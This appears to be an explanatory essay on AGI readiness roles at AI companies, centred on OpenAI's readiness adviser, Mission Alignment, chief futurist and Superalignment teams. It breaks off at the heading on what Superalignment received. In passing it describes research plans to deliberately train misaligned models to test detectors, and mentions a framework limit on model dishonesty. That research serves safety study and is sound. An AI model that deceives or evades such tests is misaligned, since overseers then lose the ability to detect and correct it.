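# AGI readiness roles at AI companies: safety work or status, and how to tell

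## What AGI readiness roles are, and the rival readings of them

AGI readiness roles are jobs and teams at artificial intelligence companies whose stated task is to prepare for the risks and effects of more capable AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. The roles' titles vary by company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness until October 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board.

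People who follow the industry disagree about whether AGI readiness roles do much good. Defenders point to the tests, policies and decisions that came out of them. Critics say the roles mainly improve the company's reputation and give the holder a platform. AGI has the least settled definition of the few terms needed to follow this debate.

### AGI, readiness and the documents that go with them

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) points out that this sets three conditions: the system must cover a broad range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely on its own. The definition does not require consciousness or emotion. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* sets a lower bar, requiring only that systems be "generally smarter than humans", which a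 system might achieve while still needing a person's help. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk. Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels, based on how well they perform and how general they are.

A system can perform well without being general, and vice versa. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore holds that AGI arrived years ago, when machines began to have language. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet first.

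The companies have not made clear what counts as AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract (it once did, in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). At its release the model scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on a test closer to ordinary office work, so whether it counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. No generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026).

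If nobody can say when AGI arrives, there is no way to judge whether someone hired to prepare for it did so in time. Miles Brundage, who held the OpenAI advisory post, used a definition of readiness that can be checked against the model a company is shipping this month. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he took readiness to mean roughly being able to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" safely, securely and beneficially.

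Outsiders can read about a company's readiness in two kinds of document. One is the frontier safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. ("Frontier" means the most capable models of the day.) For example, under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives real help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat, and the company may not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of the twelve, from the coding company Magic, is titled "AGI Readiness Policy". All twelve contain some provision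 for accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development.

A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. Readers can use it to see which of the checks set out in the company's framework were carried out. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to disclose the scope of its testing for major releases, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deploying the model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators took part.

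### What people in these posts do

The word "readiness" covers jobs with little in common. Some are advisory. Brundage led a team that advised OpenAI's executives and board. Its task, according to Fortune (2024), was to think about policies to help "both the company and society at large" prepare. People who receive such advice are free not to act on it.

Others test models for dangerous capabilities. Any power they have comes from rules about what must happen after a bad result. At Amazon, the evaluating team must report any model that crosses a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. A third group researches safeguards, which are methods for keeping a capable model under control or out of the wrong hands. OpenAI's Superalignment team had this job and aimed to work out within four years how to make superintelligent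 systems safe. These researchers can solve the scientific problem and still change nothing if product teams never adopt their methods.

Other roles have written duties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must make sure that the company's framework is well designed and that the company follows it. Staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously. If a model needs stronger safeguards than the company has ready, the officer and the chief executive may jointly approve interim measures. Magic's policy gives a staff member the more modest role of reporting to the board every quarter on how far the company has implemented it.

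Review councils spread the work over several people. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, then decides and may accept any remaining risk. At Naver, the South Korean internet company, a working group chooses which risks to bring to the board, which makes the final decision. Finally, some people explain the company's mission to its staff and the public, as OpenAI's Mission Alignment team did after taking over some of the AGI Readiness team's projects. Safety work and communications are hardest to tell apart in this role, because a good explanation of why the company is careful serves both.

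Few readiness roles carry decision rights, meaning formal power to approve, delay or stop a model's training or release, as opposed to the right to be heard. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is unusually clear about who holds this power, since its chief executive has delegated to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe. NVIDIA's framework gives its risk teams authority to intervene in development timelines and launches but does not specify what happens when a product chief objects. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded these arrangements in December 2025.

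Decision rights are useful evidence of whether a role is safety work or status, but they don't settle the question. An adviser whom the chief executive trusts may delay a launch with one conversation, while an officer with a veto may go years without using it, either because nothing called for it or because using it would end the officer's career. Written decision rights do make it easier to find out who approved a model that was released with weak safeguards.

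### Three readings of the same post

On the substantive reading, a readiness post leads the company to build, test or release things differently than it would have without the post. A long list of memos and evaluations does not establish this, because the security team might have run the same tests anyway, in which case the post added only a title.

The reputational reading is that an AGI readiness role mainly brings esteem to the company and to the person who holds it. The company can show regulators, recruits and investors that somebody is looking after the dangers. Presenting an activity as safety work to gain trust it does not earn is usually called "safety-washing". The holder gets a title, invitations and a hearing on public questions. This reading can be true even if everyone involved is sincere and the holder works hard, because the holder may write excellent advice that no one with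 power over a release ever acts on.

On a mixed reading, the role serves both safety work and status, in proportions that change over time. A company might create a team in earnest and lose interest once commercial pressure grows. Or it might create one for show, then hire someone who takes the job description literally and insists on the tests. This reading is the easiest to believe, so it should be held to the strictest standard. It will fit any evidence unless it includes dates and identifies specific decisions made before and after a specific change in budget or reporting line.

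Much of the disagreement between the readings comes from confusing influence with prestige. Someone who advises a chief executive needs influence over decisions, which means attending the meetings where they are made, seeing test results in time and having enough credibility to deliver bad news. Wanting those things is not a sign of vanity, because a readiness adviser is useless without them. Personal prestige is esteem that attaches to the holder and outlasts the job. For example, Lawfare's contributor biography, *Miles Brundage*, still lists his OpenAI readiness title next to a later post as head of an AI verification institute. That is a mild form of prestige, and it proves nothing about his motives, since biographies normally list past jobs.

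In practice, prestige and influence reinforce each other. A well-known adviser is harder to ignore or dismiss, so prestige outside the company can bring influence inside it, and a record of influence gives outsiders a reason to invite the adviser. An adviser's fame is therefore weak evidence for either reading. Better evidence would be what the adviser used it for and whether it changed a decision.

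### Decoupling and symbolic structures

Sociologists studied this problem long before AI companies existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations keep so many offices and procedures that seem to have little to do with their daily work. They argued that an organisation has to get its work done, but also has to look like a proper organisation of its kind to the people who supply money, staff and permission. The structures that make it look proper often get in the way of the work. The organisation therefore keeps its formal structure on paper and runs its daily work separately, and managers avoid inspecting the gap too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

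Their example is the No Smoking sign, which a firm needs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. They mention safety departments in the same passage. Under decoupling, goals become vague, evaluation becomes a ritual, and data on results disappear. Hospitals, for example, count how many patients they treated but not how many they cured. A readiness team that reported how many workshops it held, but never a change to a release, would fit this pattern.

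The article offers only limited support for a cynical view of these roles. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence such ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit themselves to the facade also commit themselves to making things work behind it. They also held that a unit gains internal power as its standing on outside measures rises. This supports the mixed reading, since it explains how a post created for appearances could gain real influence. The article is also theoretical. It sets out six propositions and suggests experiments that might test them, with illustrations mostly from schools, hospitals and government. It describes what a hollow post would look like but doesn't establish whether any particular post is hollow.

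In 1992, Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described a related process that starts with outside rules. The everyday example is the equal-opportunity office. American civil rights law forbade employers to discriminate but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers could not be sure how to comply. Opening an office or appointing an officer visibly showed effort, and if the arrangement survived legal challenge, other employers copied it. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, Edelman found this response likely where a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and is weakly enforced. In a 1999 article, Edelman and two colleagues added that courts could come to accept a firm's grievance procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, however little it reduced discrimination, though some courts refused. A chapter of Edelman's 2016 book is titled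 "Legal Deference to Symbolic Compliance".

A decoupled office is a gap inside the organisation, while a symbolic structure, in Edelman's sense, also shapes the standard by which outsiders judge the organisation, and so can mislead them. Some of the same conditions exist in frontier AI. Google DeepMind's framework allows a release if, for example, the company itself assesses that its measures have brought the risk to "an appropriate level". A numerical limit does not automatically help. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, requires the model to be dishonest less than half the time on one test. The order of events is familiar too, since companies wrote frameworks voluntarily and California then made publishing one a legal duty. But the California law also requires developers to comply with what they publish, so a framework that exists only on paper would break it.

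### What outsiders cannot see

It is hard to tell which reading fits a given post because the best evidence is private. Advice to executives and boards is confidential, often for good reasons. It may concern security holes, unreleased products or colleagues, and advisers would be less candid if every memo were public. So a company that followed its adviser's advice and one that ignored it can look the same to outsiders. Published frameworks and system cards help somewhat, but the company writes them and chooses what to leave out.

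Departing staff supply some of the missing information, but they aren't a representative sample. People who resign over safety are more likely to be unhappy with it than those who stay, so their accounts may be too negative. Those who stay have salaries and shares to protect, which may make their accounts too positive. Contracts have also distorted the record. Until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Anthropic's framework rules out agreements that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns.

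Even former employees who are free to talk have reasons to hold back. Obsolete describes a tradeoff in which public criticism puts pressure on a company and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages careful people from applying to work there. Losing those applicants does no harm if the leadership won't listen to anyone, but if it might listen, driving away the people most likely to speak up could do real damage. A polite farewell could therefore come from someone who had a good experience, or from someone who had a bad one but still has some hope for the colleagues left behind. Interviews with current ethics staff include some people whose views resignation letters leave out.

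Even if every memo were public, the hardest gap in the evidence would remain. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives usable help with a pathogen, and the company fixes it before release. The public sees an ordinary launch and no disaster, just as it would have if the model had been harmless from the start. Meyer and Rowan described a similar problem in accounting. Nobody can say clearly what a safety department adds to a firm's output, so accountants value it at what such departments cost in the outside world, whether or not it contributes anything measurable. Defenders of readiness roles therefore cannot count quiet years as successes, nor can critics treat the lack of a visible rescue as proof that the roles prevented nothing. A dated test result followed by a change to the model or a delayed launch is better evidence than either.

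## OpenAI's AGI Readiness adviser and the Mission Alignment team that followed

AGI readiness roles take their name from a post that Miles Brundage held at OpenAI until October 2024. Brundage joined the company in 2018 as a research scientist on its policy team, after a doctorate on the human and social side of science and technology and a postdoc at Oxford. He later ran Policy Research, then became Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, with an AGI Readiness team. OpenAI disbanded that team when he left. Some of its projects passed to a newer group, Mission Alignment, which OpenAI broke up in early 2026. That group's head, Joshua Achiam, then took the title of chief futurist and left the company that summer.

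### What the adviser did

The fullest account of the job is Brundage's farewell essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote that while advising OpenAI's executives and board, he had begun to distinguish the company's own readiness to look after increasingly powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage them. For him, the world's readiness included governments regulating OpenAI and its competitors. NBC DFW reported that the team's brief covered both kinds of readiness.

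To judge whether the company is ready, an adviser needs to know about unreleased models and internal plans, and needs access to someone who can change them. An employee is well placed for that. Preparing the world means persuading legislators, officials and the public, who have good reason to discount what an AI company's employee tells them about AI policy. The employer may also disagree with the adviser about that policy. OpenAI formally opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Obsolete calls the first major binding AI safety bill in the United States. The governor vetoed it on September 29, 2024, less than four weeks before Brundage announced his departure. What Brundage told the company about the bill, if anything, is not public.

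Brundage wrote that he had told executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do to be ready and where the gaps were. His essay does not list the gaps, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI later closed them.

Brundage thought the term AGI was misleading because it suggests a single threshold. His team worked on "levels of AI", adding detail to a five-step scale that OpenAI had shown its staff in July 2024. The Decoder lists the levels, from lowest to highest, as chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems about as well as a person, agents that take actions, innovators that make new inventions, and systems that do the work of an entire organisation. Managers told employees that July that the company was about to reach the second level.

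A scale like this could help with readiness planning, because a company can decide what should be in place before it sells an agent that acts on a customer's computer, whether or not anyone calls that agent AGI. The published version was too rough for that. Fortune (2024) asked whether a system that helped to invent a cure for cancer would count as AGI at the fourth level, and where superintelligence belonged. Google DeepMind's scale, published the year before, has no step for doing an organisation's work. OpenAI's levels also rank what a system can do, not how much harm it can do, so someone would still have to write the rule connecting each level to a safeguard. Brundage hoped that he and OpenAI would publish a related paper soon.

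AGI Readiness also included an Economic Research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, until shortly before Brundage left. This work clearly concerned the world's readiness, since governments can hardly prepare for effects on jobs and wages that nobody has measured.

Defenders of the AGI Readiness post sometimes credit it with achievements that came from Brundage's earlier work at OpenAI. Brundage credited the teams he had led, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outside specialists try to make a model misbehave before its release, and with driving the first several system cards. He did not divide the credit between the two teams, but the timing suggests that it belongs to Policy Research, because this was the early work on both efforts and the readiness post was his last. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another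 AI safety expert*, describes a job that narrowed over the years, from developing methods of safety testing and studying current questions of governance to focusing only on a possible superhuman AGI.

So the red teaming programme and the system cards are good evidence that Brundage could change how OpenAI released its models, but poor evidence that the readiness post did. If anything, the comparison favours his older, plainer title, because a system card is part of releasing a product and outsiders would notice if it were missing, whereas they couldn't tell if a memo to the board was never written.

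### The reasons Brundage gave

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and said he found it hard to rank them.

The first was that staying kept him from research he thought important. He had no time for several topics, and OpenAI had become so prominent, and its publications so closely examined from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had sometimes disagreed with the company's stance on reviewing publications. He had helped write several versions of its policy and thought some limits were reasonable in a company, but for him "the constraints have become too much".

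Brundage also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased. He wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working every day with the people in it, and that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He believed that capabilities were improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act sooner, but he had noticed that people often dismiss this as hype when it comes from a company selling the technology. His OpenAI affiliation got him the attention of the audience he most wanted to reach but also made that audience less likely to believe him, which complicates the idea that a readiness title mainly brings its holder prestige.

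His third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. The executives and the board had heard his views on OpenAI's readiness, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside the company.

Brundage then wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. A company several years away from building a dangerous system can be unready without having neglected anything. But Brundage did not say that OpenAI was on track. He wrote that this would depend on how its safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed its incentives, and how hard the safety problems turned out to be. He called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction,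 but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working in AI policy for the rest of his career.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would give Brundage "the opportunity to have an impact on a wider scale". The company offered funding for his next venture, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not ask to review the results before publication. When he wrote the essay, he had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

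Mishkin's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. OpenAI distributed the rest of the staff among other teams, and Brundage worked with Achiam to move some of the projects to Mission Alignment.

### Rosie Campbell's farewell note

Rosie Campbell's experience of the redistribution was less orderly than that of some other staff may have been. She had joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the service through which other companies use its models. She then moved to Policy Research, where she worked closely with Brundage on governance and AGI readiness. She resigned in late 2024 and published the message she had sent to her colleagues.

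In her note, Campbell said she was glad that OpenAI had supported neglected and slightly odd policy research, such as work on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether digital systems might be sentient. But with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she no longer saw a place for herself to continue such work inside the company, and she thought she could pursue the mission more effectively elsewhere. She was also unsettled by changes over the previous year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the culture.

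Campbell's note is useful because she described what was left for someone who had been doing the research, while Brundage, as the manager arranging the transfers, described where the company was sending people and projects. Her note shows that the reorganisation ended the work for at least one experienced member of staff, whatever the organisation chart recorded, but it doesn't show that the same happened to everyone.

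Campbell also left her colleagues with a reminder that the mission was more than building AGI, and asked them to take seriously the possibility that the current approach to safety would not be enough for the far more powerful systems that might arrive within the decade. Brundage's assessment was similar. Neither accused a named executive of ignoring a specific warning.

Obsolete found that of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, only five still worked at the company in October 2024. Obsolete concedes that five years is a very long time at a young technology company. Without a comparison group, the figure is also weak evidence about safety in particular.

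### Were the executives listening?

Brundage wrote in his essay that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board what the gaps were. Obsolete quotes a Twitter commenter, @renormalized, who doubted that Brundage expected to have nothing new to say about AI policy in future. The commenter inferred that he had finished telling the executives about it because "he saw they weren't listening".

The argument assumes Brundage said he was finished, but he wrote that he had done "much of" what he set out to do and had said "a fair amount". An adviser who has explained the main gaps may well find that the next memo adds little, whether the company is closing those gaps or has ignored the first memo.

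His message to colleagues, which Obsolete reprints, can support either side. Brundage warned that OpenAI would not make the right decisions if it succumbed to groupthink, and that there was only so much time to improve its culture and processes. People seldom write that about a place where all is well. But he also told his colleagues that they almost always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. He was known for raising concerns himself, and he probably would not have given this advice if the executives had punished him for it. The message is evidence only about whether staff were free to speak, not about whether they were heeded.

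It is more telling that OpenAI disbanded the team when Brundage left and did not appoint another readiness adviser to report to the executives and the board. A company that relied on the advice would more likely have replaced him, as it would a head of security who resigned. OpenAI may instead have shaped the post around one long-serving employee, and companies often let such posts lapse, but even then it felt it could do without the function.

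Brundage himself said that he had delivered his advice and that outside work had become more useful. He later founded a nonprofit, which fits this friendlier explanation. But the hostile explanation, that executives ignored him, could also be true, because being ignored would make outside work more useful.

Meyer proposed a less dramatic explanation that neither camp mentions much. Fast-growing technology companies often hire senior people above or alongside early employees, who end up with smaller jobs. Silicon Valley calls this "getting layered". OpenAI had hired Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, to deal with governments, and then Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, to run global affairs. In Meyer's account, some of Brundage's near-term policy work went to those two. The economists then went to Chatterji, which Meyer suggested may have been the last straw. Brundage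 did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment. One detail in Brundage's essay supports this explanation. He wrote that Economic Research had been part of his team "until recently", so the readiness team had begun to shrink before he announced he was leaving.

Obsolete also suggested that Brundage's departure may have been connected to OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation, which was reportedly a condition of keeping $6.6 billion it had just raised. Brundage had written in 2019 that the company's nonprofit status was part of what attracted him. He did not cite the restructuring as a reason for leaving in 2024, and there is little evidence of a connection besides the timing.

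The absence of grievances in the essay proves little. Brundage thanked some thirty people for commenting on earlier drafts, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and he was still considering an offer of money from OpenAI. Any grievance was unlikely to remain in the final version under those conditions. But Brundage still wrote that OpenAI was not ready for AGI, which makes him more believable when he says that the leadership already agreed.

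The evidence suggests that the internal part of Brundage's job had been shrinking, and probably becoming less valuable, for some time before he left. He also seems to have had good separate reasons to want the external part. It remains unknown whether executives acted on what he told them.

### Mission Alignment: a safety team or a way of explaining the mission?

Mission Alignment inherited some of Brundage's projects but did not replace his team. On September 25, 2024, about a month before Brundage left, Altman announced that Achiam would lead it. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and two important researchers announced their resignations the same day. Achiam had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and later became an AI safety researcher there.

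The team was still small when it closed. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved it in recent weeks and moved its seven employees elsewhere, while Data Phoenix put the number at six or seven. Sources differ more on what the team did. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, described it as a team that kept the company's models safe and in line with human values. OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the mission and the impact of AI. Data Phoenix's description fell between these two and added that the team was meant to keep the company's internal operations consistent with its mission.

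The name probably caused some of the confusion. In AI research, "alignment" means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and OpenAI's earlier Superalignment team worked on this problem. "Mission Alignment" meant aligning the company with its mission. A reader who knew only the technical sense would mistake the closure for the end of another safety research team.

OpenAI had a motive to describe the team modestly, since closing a support function attracts less attention than closing a safety team. But evidence from before the closure supports that description. A biography of Achiam that still gives his old title, reproduced in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), states that he supported the organisation in "defining and evangelizing the mission", and evangelizing is communications work.

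Achiam's own account at the same event makes the team sound more like a small research office. He said he had concentrated on how AI might affect international security and how philanthropies could use AI to help people. He had also looked at new kinds of risk that current safety frameworks might miss. The last is clearly safety work, and a team that tests for a fixed list of dangers may never do it. But in summarizing the year, he listed subjects he had studied and did not mention any model that OpenAI changed or launch that it postponed.

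On this evidence, it is wrong, or at least much too strong, to describe Mission Alignment as a team that kept models safe. When OpenAI closed the team, it lost no known capacity to test or restrain a model, but it did lose a group whose job was to ask whether the company was living up to its purpose. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, a spokesperson said this work now ran through the whole company. That may be true, but it is nearly impossible to check, because work spread across a company has no separate budget or manager whose loss outsiders could notice. OpenAI also told Data Phoenix that the staff had moved to similar work in other roles, without specifying which, and attributed the change to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company.

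### The chief futurist

Achiam announced his new role in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, which appeared in February 2026 in a newsletter from OpenAI's global affairs department. His goal was to support OpenAI's mission by studying how the world would change in response to AI. One colleague, Jason Pruet, joined him. Pruet is a physicist who had worked in the American national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community.

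One of the two main subjects they chose was the unexpected ways AI might interact with world events and with progress in other sciences. The other was "test time compute", the computing power a model uses to think longer about a question and get a better answer. Achiam thought this had surprising consequences for competition between companies and between nations, since whoever can afford more of it can solve harder problems with the same model.

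At the OpenAI event later that month, he called the role "novel and experimental." He said that in a good week he read widely, talked to specialists, policymakers and people with no connection to AI, and wrote explanations for colleagues and the public. He hoped that he and Pruet would publish an essay about every two weeks on the social, economic, scientific or security effects of AI. When difficult questions came up inside OpenAI about how its technology would appear in the world, he liked to give his "two cents" and argue for the public interest.

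Brundage said he advised OpenAI's executives and board, whereas Achiam wanted to give information and ideas to "people, scientists, and policymakers". Achiam's influence over the company's own decisions seems to have depended on joining discussions and persuading people. He could still have had some influence that way, given his more than eight years at the company. But the description of his role includes no duty to report on whether OpenAI was ready, so no one could point to a required report that the company had ignored.

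The first product was a paper on international security, which Achiam wrote with Pruet, Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and others at OpenAI. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, summarised it in the same newsletter. The paper argues that experts disagree so widely about how fast AI will advance that the uncertainty is itself a danger, because governments working from different forecasts may misjudge one another. Baker concluded that governments should adapt without waiting for better evidence, and warned of the gap between what AI can do and what institutions use it for.

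This is a serious argument, and it is also a convenient one for a company that sells AI to governments. The same is true of the summary of the February event, which emphasized computing capacity as a foundation of national power when OpenAI needed enormous amounts of it. Not all of Achiam's positions suited his employer, since he also argued that societies should consider new or larger social safety nets in case the economy could not adapt to AI quickly enough by itself. Still, a futurist on a company's payroll faces the difficulty that Brundage had left to escape, which is that readers have to wonder what the same person would have written elsewhere, even when the analysis is right.

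The post also involved speaking publicly for the company. At an OpenAI forum discussion in April 2026, Achiam joined Altman and a colleague, Adrien Ecoffet, to present the company's new blueprint on superintelligence and explain why the public debate had to begin now.

Achiam left in the summer of 2026, about half a year after taking the futurist title. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* described the exit as part of a wave of departures before the company's expected IPO. Others who left included the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer, the head of ethics and the head of safety systems. An unnamed source told Axios that people viewed the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. That remark is about the whole group and does not single out Achiam, so it is little help in judging how the futurist post had gone.

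### What outlasted the teams

The work that lasted best began before the readiness title existed. OpenAI still issues system cards, and other developers publish them too. Outside testing has also continued and become more intrusive. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced arrangements under which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on the company's premises. These assessments share with Brundage's red teaming programme the idea of letting outsiders in, but OpenAI was under many other pressures to do so by 2026, and nothing establishes that the assessments grew out of his programme.

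The economics group was the part of the AGI Readiness team that most clearly survived, continuing as a unit under a senior executive, but its purpose remained unsettled. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays a report by Wired, whose sources said that at least two members of the group had resigned in frustration over what they saw as censorship. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the group was drifting away from real research and towards acting as its employer's propaganda arm. Shortly afterwards, Kwon sent staff a memo arguing that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. His position is defensible for a company that is itself causing the economic changes in question, but it also gives researchers with unwelcome findings a reason to expect delay, and it recalls Brundage's complaint about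 publishing.

By mid-2025 OpenAI had a paper defining five levels of general AI capability but had not released it. This may well be the paper that Brundage had hoped to publish, or a later version of it, but that is a guess. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, the paper had become a source of friction with Microsoft. The contract behind the companies' $13 billion partnership restricted Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, and a paper arguing that AGI comes in degrees made it harder to say when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the clause appeared to end on April 27, 2026, which would remove that obstacle to releasing the paper.

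After leaving OpenAI, Brundage continued the half of the job that concerned the world outside the company. Lawfare lists him as founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where he has proposed independent audits of AI companies. Any success the institute has would support his decision to leave, but would be only indirect evidence for the value of his old post.

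Mission Alignment's most visible legacy is research on international security, which Achiam studied as head of the team and made the topic of his first paper as futurist. The team also had the wider job of explaining the mission. If OpenAI is right that everyone now does that job, no single successor can be identified.

The closest successor to both Brundage's and Achiam's roles is a team called Strategic Futures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, announced in June 2026 that he would join OpenAI to lead it from July 6. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he described a small team, reporting to Kwon, that would shape the company's policy on catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves and the labour market. This covers much of what Brundage worked on, including economics, although OpenAI has not presented the team as a continuation of earlier work. Ball told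 Axios (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026) that a frontier lab was "a new kind of institution" and that he wanted to help shape it while it was young. Kwon welcomed him as someone who had thought seriously about risk and governance.

Ball, unlike Brundage, kept an outside fellowship at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, and this difference might matter. He also publishes under his own name on OpenAI's website. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a November 18 essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, discusses where AI might take society in the long run and carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. A disclaimer like that would have eased part of Brundage's difficulty with publishing. It will be tested when Ball, as head of Strategic Futures, wants to publish something that OpenAI would prefer to keep quiet.

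## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the computing power it was promised

Advising executives, as Miles Brundage did for OpenAI, takes little more than time and access. Experiments on large AI models also take computing power, or "compute", meaning many specialised chips running for long periods. OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which had two well-known leaders and existed from July 2023 to May 2024. According to people familiar with the team's work, it never got close to that amount.

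### The announcement of July 2023

OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. The company wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It admitted that it had no way to control such a system, because the usual training method relied on people supervising a model, and people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than they are.

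Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. They planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment work as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. Before trusting it, they would use AI to help people judge work that was too hard to check alone, search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them. Nearly all of this required training or running large models, so the team could not do its job without compute.

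OpenAI already had an alignment team, and Leike said most of its members had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The main additions were therefore Sutskever, some recruits and the compute. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

### What the 20% committed OpenAI to

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement. At the top, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

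OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", which fixed the amount at a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. The South China Morning Post reported instead that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured "over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a growing total.

The difference is large. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge, uses 100 units in the first year, and doubles its use every year after that. The pledge comes to 20 units in total, and the company can deliver them evenly or leave most until the end.

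| Year | Total compute used | Even delivery | Share of total | Late delivery | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5 | 1.25% | 1 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 5 | 0.6% | 17 | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | 20 | 1.3% |

On either schedule, the company fulfills its promise by spending 1.3% of its compute on the problem. Someone who thought it had promised a fifth of all its compute would expect 300 units, fifteen times what the promise requires.

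It was also unclear who would get the compute. "This effort" sounds like the new team, but in the longer version the compute is for a research problem, which other teams could work on too. But compute used to make current models such as ChatGPT safer would not count towards superintelligence alignment on any natural reading of the announcement, because OpenAI described that as separate work it was already doing.

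### What the team received

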